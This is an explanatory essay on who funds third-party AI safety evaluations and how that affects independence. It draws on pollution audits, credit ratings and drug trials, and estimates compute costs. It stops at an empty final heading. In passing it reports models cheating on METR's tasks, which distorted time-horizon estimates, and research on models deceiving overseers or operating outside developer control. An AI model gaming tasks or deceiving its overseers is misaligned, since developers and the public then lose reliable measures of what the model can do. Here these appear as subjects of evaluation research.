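# Who should pay for AI safety evaluation: industry, government or donors, and what each means for independence, staff and compute

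## Who tests frontier AI models and who pays them

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of whether the model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, or tends to do things its maker never intended, such as lying to users. Developers, the companies that train AI models, run many of these tests on their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Testing by government institutes, non-profits and commercial firms is called third-party evaluation. An outside evaluator needs money, skilled people, computing power and permission to use the model. Before release, only the developer can give that permission.

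In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers did not expect, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access to their companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that at the end of the month executives of six companies signed a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. These commitments did not settle who would pay for the evaluations. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed funding, access and reporting lines as open questions, and quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that "the problem, as always, is money".

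### From test design to written finding

To design an evaluation, someone chooses which harm to look for and creates tasks and a scoring rule to test for it. For hacking, the model might have to break into a set of deliberately vulnerable servers, and its score would be the share it breaks into. One organization can design the evaluation and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford, lists four options for who does the design work: a government agency, a contractor working for the government, an outside group funded by a grant, or the AI company itself.

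An AI company may pay for the questions used to test its own models. The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. OpenAI also has the problem statements and solutions, except for 50 questions that Epoch AI held back. FrontierMath measures mathematical skill rather than danger, but a company could also pay for a safety test of its own models and hold most of the answers.

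The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, tools such as a code interpreter, repeated attempts or further training. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task, it has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have drawn it out. A negative result therefore depends on how hard the tester tried, which takes staff time and computing power. An evaluator short of either will tend to report a safer-looking model than a well-resourced evaluator would. This is a practical concern, since *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers limiting what evaluators could see and demanding results on very tight deadlines.

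The evaluator then interprets the scores and writes a finding. Much of what the public sees of this finding is in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to name the exact version of the system, its permitted uses, the tools attached to it and whatever the evaluator left out. They also want evaluators to reassess the model when the developer updates it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a separate record of how an audit came about, since a system card describes the model and includes little about the audit's circumstances. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), similarly asks for enough detail to let a reader judge the quality and limits of the evaluation. There is no settled format, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that an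 international network of such institutes met in San Diego and could not agree on how flexible a report template should be.

Developers may use these findings to decide whether to add safeguards (such as making the public version refuse hacking requests), fix a fault and test again, disclose the behaviour, or postpone the release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have tied their release decisions to capability thresholds, and that the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. In Illinois, a July 2026 law will require large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. In September 2026, California created a state designation for private evaluators, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but it does not require any developer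 to hire one.

Developers' promises leave them much discretion over whether to use outside testers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the OpenAI framework of the time, under which OpenAI would bring in outside testers if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of the test. UK AISI has written that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a critical forum post, cites that admission and argues that a regime built on testing reverses the burden of proof, because development goes ahead until an outsider demonstrates danger. One can reject the post's conclusion,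 since evaluation doesn't rule out stricter controls. But where only a demonstrated danger stops a release, an evaluator who misses one for lack of money or courage has in effect approved the release.

### The evaluators

The developer's own staff test a model first and do the most testing. They have the fullest access and the most computing power, and their employer wants to ship the product. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said her company used three kinds of outside help: a network of red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave), specialist assessments by bodies such as the government institutes, and independent research, some of which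 OpenAI funded.

Three government bodies matter most here. UK AISI is part of the British government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, and that November CAISI and UK AISI published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Both institutes began by relying on voluntary commitments from the companies. The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis because the AI Act established it and gave it a mandate to evaluate general-purpose models, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) explains.

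METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best known of the non-profits. It relies mainly on donations and measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. It has also run a pilot study, described in its *Why donate?*, of the risk that AI agents inside a developer begin operating outside the developer's control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Other evaluators are firms that charge for the work. Two are small specialists: Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, and Irregular, which concentrates on security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names both, along with METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, as typical of a field made up of a few private evaluators and a few government agencies. Accenture, a very large consultancy, is in the market through Faculty, the AI firm it owns, and Anthropic has partnered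 with Accenture to build an evaluation practice.

These categories describe where most of an organisation's money comes from, but they overlap. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists Apollo Research among 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. METR has a small technical assistance contract with the EU AI Office. In February 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, whose main business was providing training data for AI, as the first outside company to assess models on its behalf. Philanthropy also reaches government testing through a $63,000 grant from Founders Pledge to the EvalEval Coalition, a research group whose format for recording evaluation results CAISI has adopted. Anyone judging a particular evaluation therefore needs to know who paid for it, which can't be inferred from the organisation's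 category.

### What "independent" can mean

Nearly every organization in this field calls itself independent, but independence involves at least four separate questions: who pays the evaluator, who grants access to the model, who controls publication, and where the staff come from. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. An evaluator can therefore be free of the developer's influence on one of these points and still be subject to it on the others.

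Financial independence means that the evaluator's income does not depend on the tested developer or on what the evaluator finds. A fee from the developer fails that test, and regular contracts from a single customer reduce independence further, as *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out. In-kind support, such as free use of a model or computing credits, is harder to classify. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) judges independence by who can take the resource away. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period of the grant, and credits from a provider as only partly under its control.

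Donated money cannot buy evaluators access to developers' systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards are good enough. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, expects tighter security requirements to make access even harder. Adan and colleagues also write that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access in the future.

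Adan and colleagues give an example of dependence that involves no developer's money. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and received credit as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the principal testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. The example shows that contributing to a test does not amount to being able to carry one out, though they note that it does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

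Editorial independence means that the evaluator decides what it concludes and publishes. A contract can protect this independence even when the developer pays the evaluator. An unpaid evaluator can still lack it if the developer requires approval of the text as a condition of access.

People who know how to test frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them, which can create conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators may still hold shares in a former employer that they cannot yet sell, or may hope for a job at a company they are assessing. But METR's founder Beth Barnes explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the labs. A rule against hiring former developer staff would remove a conflict of interest,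 but evaluators would also lose much of their expertise.

METR is funded by donors but still has ties to AI companies. It states that it has not accepted funding from them, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which makes it about as financially independent as any evaluator in this field. Yet the companies give it free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens", and it can study an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop evaluations. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding.

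### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, provides the best available count of who evaluates frontier models and who funds the work. It lists all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, and traces each to the organisation behind it and then to that organisation's funders.

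Developers ran 68% of these evaluations, about 353, on their own models, and outside evaluators ran the remaining 166 or so. That averages nearly five evaluations per system card by the developer and a little over two by outsiders. The mapping describes the visible third-party layer as thin, with the same evaluators recurring across developers, and in some cases the developers helped to fund the organisations that evaluate them.

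A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds the evaluations. Some funders would appear several times even if a modest number of funding links were assigned at random, so the researchers compared the concentration they observed with what chance would produce. They found it was significantly greater.

That result rules out chance as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that any funder shaped a finding. The cause may simply be that few funders care about the subject. Shared funding still matters if evaluators are expected to check one another's work, because two separate organisations may rely on the same source, and losing a large funder could weaken both at once.

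The 68% also has limits, because it covers only evaluations that developers chose to cite and counts a brief benchmark run the same as a month of expert testing. It excludes outside evaluations published elsewhere, and there are many of these on at least some subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a companion study of topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, examined 248 third-party sources alongside 186 release reports from developers.

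The most serious limit of this mapping is that it can include only the links that evaluators and funders disclose. An undisclosed payment from a developer would make outside evaluators look more independent than they are, while an undisclosed grant from a minor foundation would make the funding look more concentrated than it is. The size of these errors is unknown. Even a fairly open organisation may leave out smaller payments. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office by year and project, but says it may omit engagements under $30,000.

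## How a funder can influence a finding: evidence from other industries

The mapping of system cards shows which funders had an opportunity to influence a finding, but not whether any did. Better evidence comes from pollution control, credit rating and medicine, where researchers have compared paid evaluators' findings with a second measurement or with the findings of evaluators paid by someone else.

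### The routes of influence

A funder can usually influence a finding without asking anyone to change a number. The first opportunity comes before any testing, when the funder chooses the evaluator. A developer with several candidates can hire the one known for mild reports, which gives the others a reason to make their own reports milder. Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluations typically happen because a frontier company has opted in to them, or has commissioned and paid for them.

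The developer can then narrow the scope. It might ask for tests of biological knowledge but not hacking, or supply only the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. The resulting report could be accurate and still leave readers believing that the evaluator had checked for dangers it never looked at. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, treats disclosure of an audit's scope and method as critical for this reason, especially while audits differ so much.

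Shortening the testing time has a similar effect, because less elicitation tends to make the model look safer. A fixed launch date can cause this even if the developer isn't seeking that result.

Once the evaluator has a finding, the developer can block its publication. Suppose five of ten evaluations find a problem and developers suppress four of those five reports. The public then sees six reports, five of them reassuring. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing have already arisen around the deep access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. The developer can also let the report appear and then decline to renew the evaluator's contract.

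Evaluators know all this in advance. A director who expects a difficult renewal may drop the test most likely to annoy the client, or write "some evidence of" where the data would support a stronger claim. Because nobody sent an instruction, an investigator who later reads the correspondence will find nothing improper. This is probably the hardest form of influence to police.

### When leniency pays

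A small model shows how strong the pressure from renewal can be. An evaluator has found a serious problem and must choose between reporting it and writing a favourable report that it knows to be false. Let V be the yearly value of the contract, p_F the chance of renewal after a favourable report and p_U the chance after an unfavourable one. Let q be the chance that somebody exposes a false favourable report, and C the cost of exposure to the evaluator in lost clients, fines or a lost licence. Leniency pays when

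$$(p_F - p_U)\,V > q\,C$$

If an evaluator has a contract worth $2 million a year, and an unfavourable report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, that report reduces its expected income next year by $0.8 million (0.4 × $2 million). If softening the report carries a 10% chance of exposure, exposure would have to cost the evaluator more than $8 million for honesty to be the better business decision. At a 50% chance, it would have to cost more than $1.6 million. A small evaluator may not have $8 million to lose, so raising the chance of exposure deters it more than raising the fine.

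Counting only one year's income understates what the evaluator could lose. If a contract that is renewed once has a 90% chance of being renewed each time after that, the expected loss of income over three years is about $2.2 million. The loss of profit would be smaller, because the evaluator would no longer have to do the work. But most of the cost of an evaluation is salaries, and the people writing the report might lose theirs.

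The formula also applies when a ministry or a donor pays. All the figures below are assumptions.

| Funder | Yearly income | Finding the funder may not welcome | Chance of renewal after a welcome finding | After an unwelcome one | Expected income at stake next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested developer | $2 million | The model is dangerous | 90% | 50% | $0.8 million |
| Ministry | $50 million | Whichever embarrasses current policy | 95% | 90% | $2.5 million |
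| Donor worried about AI risk | $3 million | The model is fairly harmless | 80% | 70% | $0.3 million |

In this example, the ministry reacts far less strongly than the developer, but more money is at stake because the institute has a single large budget. The direction of the ministry's pressure depends on politics, since a government courting AI investment may prefer reassuring findings, while one preparing controls may prefer alarming ones. The donor's grantee is under pressure to exaggerate danger. Exaggeration is also more likely to be exposed than leniency, because a developer that suspects it can rerun the test with fuller access and has a strong motive to do so. Nobody has quite the same motive to challenge a report that is too lenient on the developer.

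The model describes a temptation, and plenty of people resist temptations. Whether evaluators give in to this one is an empirical question.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on the question took place in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper: audit teams had to recertify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

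Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They left about half on the old arrangement and moved the other half, chosen at random, to a new one. Under the new arrangement the researchers:

- assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year;
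- had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning;
- in the second year, paid auditors by accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

In the model's terms, random assignment meant that a finding no longer affected next year's income, and the repeat visits raised the chance of exposure.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to some plants still under the old arrangement. Auditors at these plants had reported 7% of readings for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, while the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

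The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Plants also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants on the new arrangement, so it is hard to argue that the scheme simply attracted more honest auditors. Much of the bias in Gujarat went away when the incentives changed, which also bears on an older claim that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial however hard they try. Duflo and colleagues attribute that claim to the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors.

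The Gujarat trial doesn't show which part of the package made the difference. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. If plants choose their own auditors, they can still shop for a lenient one, even when the flat fee is generous. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the audit, and plants on the old arrangement reported paying about 24,000 rupees for work that cost an honest auditor roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Without repeat visits, a plant and its assigned auditor could agree a bribe. There is weaker, non-experimental evidence for two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, and auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at plants on the old arrangement. The trial therefore doesn't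 show that taking payment away from the tested party is enough on its own.

A sceptic can also object that the old system was so bad that almost any reform would have improved it. I think this is partly right, in that the trial provides little evidence of how much a mild conflict of interest would distort a competent evaluator's findings.

The new arrangement did not end false reporting either. Auditors under it still reported 39% of their particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while the engineers measured 14% in that band.

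After the trial, the state adopted the reforms that software could handle but postponed the one that required sending people to factories, which is a caution for anyone designing a similar scheme. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the trial, describes a statewide system introduced in 2015. Software assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors have any say in who audits whom, and plants pay a fixed fee. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from the organisation that supported the trial, the regulator's leadership had approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the court's consent, which took three years. By 2019 the regulator still had not introduced the on-site repeat measurements, and its officials were checking the audit reports themselves, on paper.

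Repeat measurements would be harder still in AI testing. In Gujarat, engineers measured the same pollutant at the same outlet as the auditors, using the same procedures and usually within a couple of weeks. Two AI evaluators can use different prompts and tools and honestly get different results, so a disagreement may reflect skill or effort. Paying them to agree could just teach them to copy each other's methods. Random assignment also requires a pool of candidates, and frontier AI has only a few specialist evaluators, while Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they must first learn a client's books, which seems to fit evaluators who must learn a developer's internal systems.

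They also note that a concentrated audit market can improve incentives, because a large auditor has a reputation to protect, but they doubt that this is enough without regulatory oversight. An AI evaluator whose income comes from two or three developers would find it much harder to survive losing a client than a large accounting firm would.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard and Poor's (S&P) used to sell its ratings to investors. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, four years after its rival Moody's made the same change. Under this issuer-pays model, the company being rated chooses and pays the agency that rates it.

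*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in bond quality can't explain the rise, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

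The average increase was about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency had more to gain or the issuer had more reason to push for a higher rating. The renewal model predicts the same pattern.

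A higher rating is not necessarily wrong, because an issuer with a contract may give the agency more private information. Other research on the same switch supports this, finding that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and that their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher later profits. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found is consistent with this, since a weak borrower with a good explanation gains most from being able to give it. Similarly, an AI developer that pays an evaluator may also show it more, and a well-informed evaluator with a conflict of interest could be more accurate than an independent one who sees very little.

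Evidence from the years around the 2008 financial crisis is less favourable to the rating agencies. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared how two teams at one agency rated collateralised debt obligations (securities built from bundles of debt). The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Better information from paying clients doesn't easily explain that gap. Research on several types of asset, summarised in the Review of Finance, found that ratings were most optimistic where agencies earned the most revenue. In 2005, agencies earned 2.5 times as much from rating structured finance, which includes collateralised debt obligations, as from rating corporate bonds.

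Jiang and colleagues could isolate the change at S&P only because Moody's had rated the same bonds. The public rarely has two evaluations of the same AI model, by evaluators with different funders, to compare.

Having investors pay for credit ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings favoured the position of the investor who was their client. The bias shrank when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but it supports applying the renewal model to ministries and donors, who also have preferences about what an evaluator finds.

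The largest difference from AI testing is that, after thousands of borrowers have repaid or defaulted, anyone can calculate how good an agency's bond ratings were. If an evaluator wrongly passes an AI model, the mistake might stay hidden for years because nobody tries to misuse the model in the way the test missed. Because the chance of exposure is low, the ratings evidence may well understate the temptation to be lenient in AI testing.

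### Drug trials and drug reviews

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on sponsorship, though nearly all of it is observational. Researchers typically collect the trials of a class of drugs, divide them by who paid, and compare the outcomes. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review of such comparisons by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covered 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that a Cochrane review of 48 papers on the same subject found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a drug or device worked, less likely to find harms and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial.

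The amount of industry involvement also seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 influential trials with industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Making the full protocol available made no clear difference. Trials that did so favoured the sponsor in 90% of cases and trials that didn't in 84%, a gap that could easily be chance. A published test plan is still useful because it lets readers see what the sponsor chose to ask, but these figures give no reason to expect it to remove a sponsor's advantage.

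Part of this has an innocent explanation. Companies try to spend money on large trials of drugs they already expect to work, and the most cited trials probably include an unusual number of successes, so a high rate of favourable results does not by itself measure bias. Sponsorship may also affect the interpretation more than the data. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* examined papers that pool the results of existing trials, when the sponsor can no longer choose which drug to test. Of the industry-supported papers, 40% recommended the experimental drug without reservation, against 22% of the rest. That difference was not statistically significant, although the researchers had found a significant one in an earlier comparison that closely matched drugs and diseases. The industry-supported papers were also of lower methodological quality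 on average, and most left out details needed to judge whether the underlying trials were sound.

The useful lesson for AI testing is that a sponsor can get a favourable study without anyone falsifying a result, by choosing the question, the comparison or the wording of the conclusion. AI evaluators have more freedom in all three than medical researchers do, because their field has fewer settled methods. The figures from medical research apply less well to AI. A drug trial usually tests whether a product works, while a safety evaluation tests whether a model is dangerous, and AI developers have no obvious equivalent of dropping unpromising drugs before an expensive trial.

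An evaluator paid by the company it judges doesn't always risk losing future payments when its finding is unfavourable. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency works to deadlines for deciding on applications. A company owes the fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, so a single rejection puts almost none of the agency's funding at risk. The industry's fees bought faster decisions. An AI developer can also rush an outside evaluator by handing over the model late, whether or not it pays the evaluator. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug when the deadline arrives, but an AI evaluator without legal powers can only report that it ran out of time, and the developer can release the model anyway.

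## Estimating the compute and model access an evaluation needs

An evaluator can estimate how much computing power and staff time a test needs before it agrees to a deadline. Most of the computing cost comes from tokens, the fragments of text (on average a little shorter than a word) that a model reads and writes. Developers charge by the million tokens, and usually charge more for writing than for reading. A run is one attempt by the model at one task. The total cost C is then

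$$C = N R\,(T_{in}P_{in} + T_{out}P_{out}) + E + I + H$$

N is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs per task. T_in and T_out are the tokens the model reads and writes per run, in millions, and P_in and P_out are the prices per million tokens. E covers elicitation, I covers infrastructure and the staff who run it, and H covers human comparison runs. In these runs, skilled people attempt the same tasks so that the evaluator can judge how hard the tasks are.

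Suppose a run reads 2 million tokens at $4 per million and writes 0.2 million at $20 per million. The run costs $12, of which $8 is for reading. Reading makes up most of the cost because the model is working as an agent, which means it uses tools to work through a task in many steps and rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one. All the figures in this budget are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
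|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 200 tasks, 10 runs each, $12 a run | $24,000 |
| Elicitation | 10 setups tried on 20 practice tasks, 5 runs each | $12,000 |
| Infrastructure and checking | 4 people for two 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour | $32,000 |
| Human comparison runs | 3 people on each of 50 eight-hour tasks at $100 an hour | $120,000 |
| Total | | $188,000 |

The main runs account for about an eighth of this total. The evaluator can reuse the human times for the next model, which would then cost $68,000 to test. A developer paying for a single test has little reason to fund work that mostly benefits later tests of its rivals' models, so a donor, a government or a fund that several developers pay into would be a natural funder for human comparison runs.

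METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what elicitation and infrastructure involve. Staff first set up access to the model and fix problems with its interface. They next try the model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results to it. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but broken infrastructure and faulty tasks force restarts, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

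Some of that time goes on checking for cheating, which can greatly change the result. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Counting runs with cheating as failures gave about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400). METR considered none of these figures robust, and it could not have settled which rule to use by buying more tokens.

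### How a small budget hides ability

The example allows 2.2 million tokens a run, which is probably too few for its eight-hour tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the institute raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task at which the most capable models succeed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. One of AISI's practice networks for hacking, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator that could afford only 10 million would have recorded no completions. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit makes progress look slower. Among models released over the past year, the trend in performance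 was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Giving 50 million tokens to each run of the 50 eight-hour tasks would raise the cost of the main runs from $24,000 to about $154,000, if every run used its full allowance and the mix of input and output tokens stayed the same. Tasks that take people weeks cost far more. AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens in a run. At the example's prices, a billion-token run would cost about $5,500, so ten runs of one task would cost more than twice as much as the original 2,000 runs.

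AISI's researchers estimate that the number of tokens a task needs is proportional to the time it takes a person, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. If all 200 tasks in the example took people five times as long, the main runs would cost between $74,000 and $120,000, and timing people on 50 forty-hour tasks would cost $600,000. This relationship is a rough guide because it comes only from hacking and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot around it.

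Extra compute doesn't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. An evaluator should therefore test at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest, the reported score is a minimum.

METR (2026) points out that in some cases the score may never level off. An evaluator can instead report the cost of reaching a fixed score with a given model. This figure would be useful in a safety report because an official could compare it with what an attacker could afford.

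### Why ten attempts may be too few

More attempts at the same task help the evaluator to find things a model does only occasionally. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in k runs is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model can carry out a particular attack in 2% of attempts. Ten runs have only an 18% chance of producing a success, and the evaluator would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. If all ten runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who pays $12 an attempt, and can tell when an attack has worked, would expect to spend about $600 to succeed once.

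Running all 200 tasks 150 times would cost $360,000. Repeating only the 20 tasks where a success would matter most makes more sense and would cost $36,000. The evaluator has to decide this early, because the developer may limit how fast it can send requests and set a deadline.

### What published evaluations have cost

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects the costs of agent tests. None of these tests was designed mainly to find dangerous abilities, but they use the same kind of long runs as tests that were.

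| Evaluation | What the money bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, tasks for a general assistant | One agent on the full set, in the most expensive case | $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | One agent, one attempt at each of 75 competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench, replication of research papers | One agent on 20 papers, with grading | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 sets of tasks, 21,730 runs | About $40,000 |
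| The same leaderboard, eight runs for each one | Estimate | About $320,000 |

The leaderboard's runs cost less than $2 each on average, against $12 in the example, which shows how much the price depends on the task and the model. The scaffold also affects the price. On one set of web-browsing tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% right, while another with a different model and scaffold got 42% right for $171. An evaluator that spends more on elicitation at the start may save money on the main runs.

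The article also describes ways to reduce the compute that testing needs. For older tests made of short questions, researchers could cut it by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best general method keeps only tasks that past models solved 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts compute by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Safety evaluators should be wary of this method because, although it preserves the ranking, it discards the tasks that earlier models nearly always failed, where a new danger is likely to appear first.

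Epoch AI has published an unusually detailed account of one evaluation's costs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, whichever came first. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

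Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and its total rose to five problems solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, and the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time. It solved two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single attempt at either would probably have failed to show that the model could solve it. Another 172 attempts on 56 problems produced no solutions.

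Even this budget contained a large error. OpenAI had not published a price for Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending using an older model's price. The real price was about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had used $545 to $572. Around 65 attempts reached that limit, which implies a bill of at least $35,000 for Astra's benchmark run. The published figure of roughly $20,000 is close to 68 times $300, so it probably reflects the intended limit.

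The researchers corrected the score by excluding a solution that had cost $405, but they could not correct for the model's pacing, which was based on the wrong figure it was shown for its remaining budget. Anyone budgeting for an unreleased model would do well to allow for a price twice as high as expected.

Adamczewski and Bloom report what the attempts cost but not who paid for them.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by proofs from a set of over 700 that OpenAI released that month. Astra's score of 3% was a fair measure of one model with one attempt and a small budget, but within two months AI had solved more of these problems than that score suggested it could.

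### The shortage of human comparison runs

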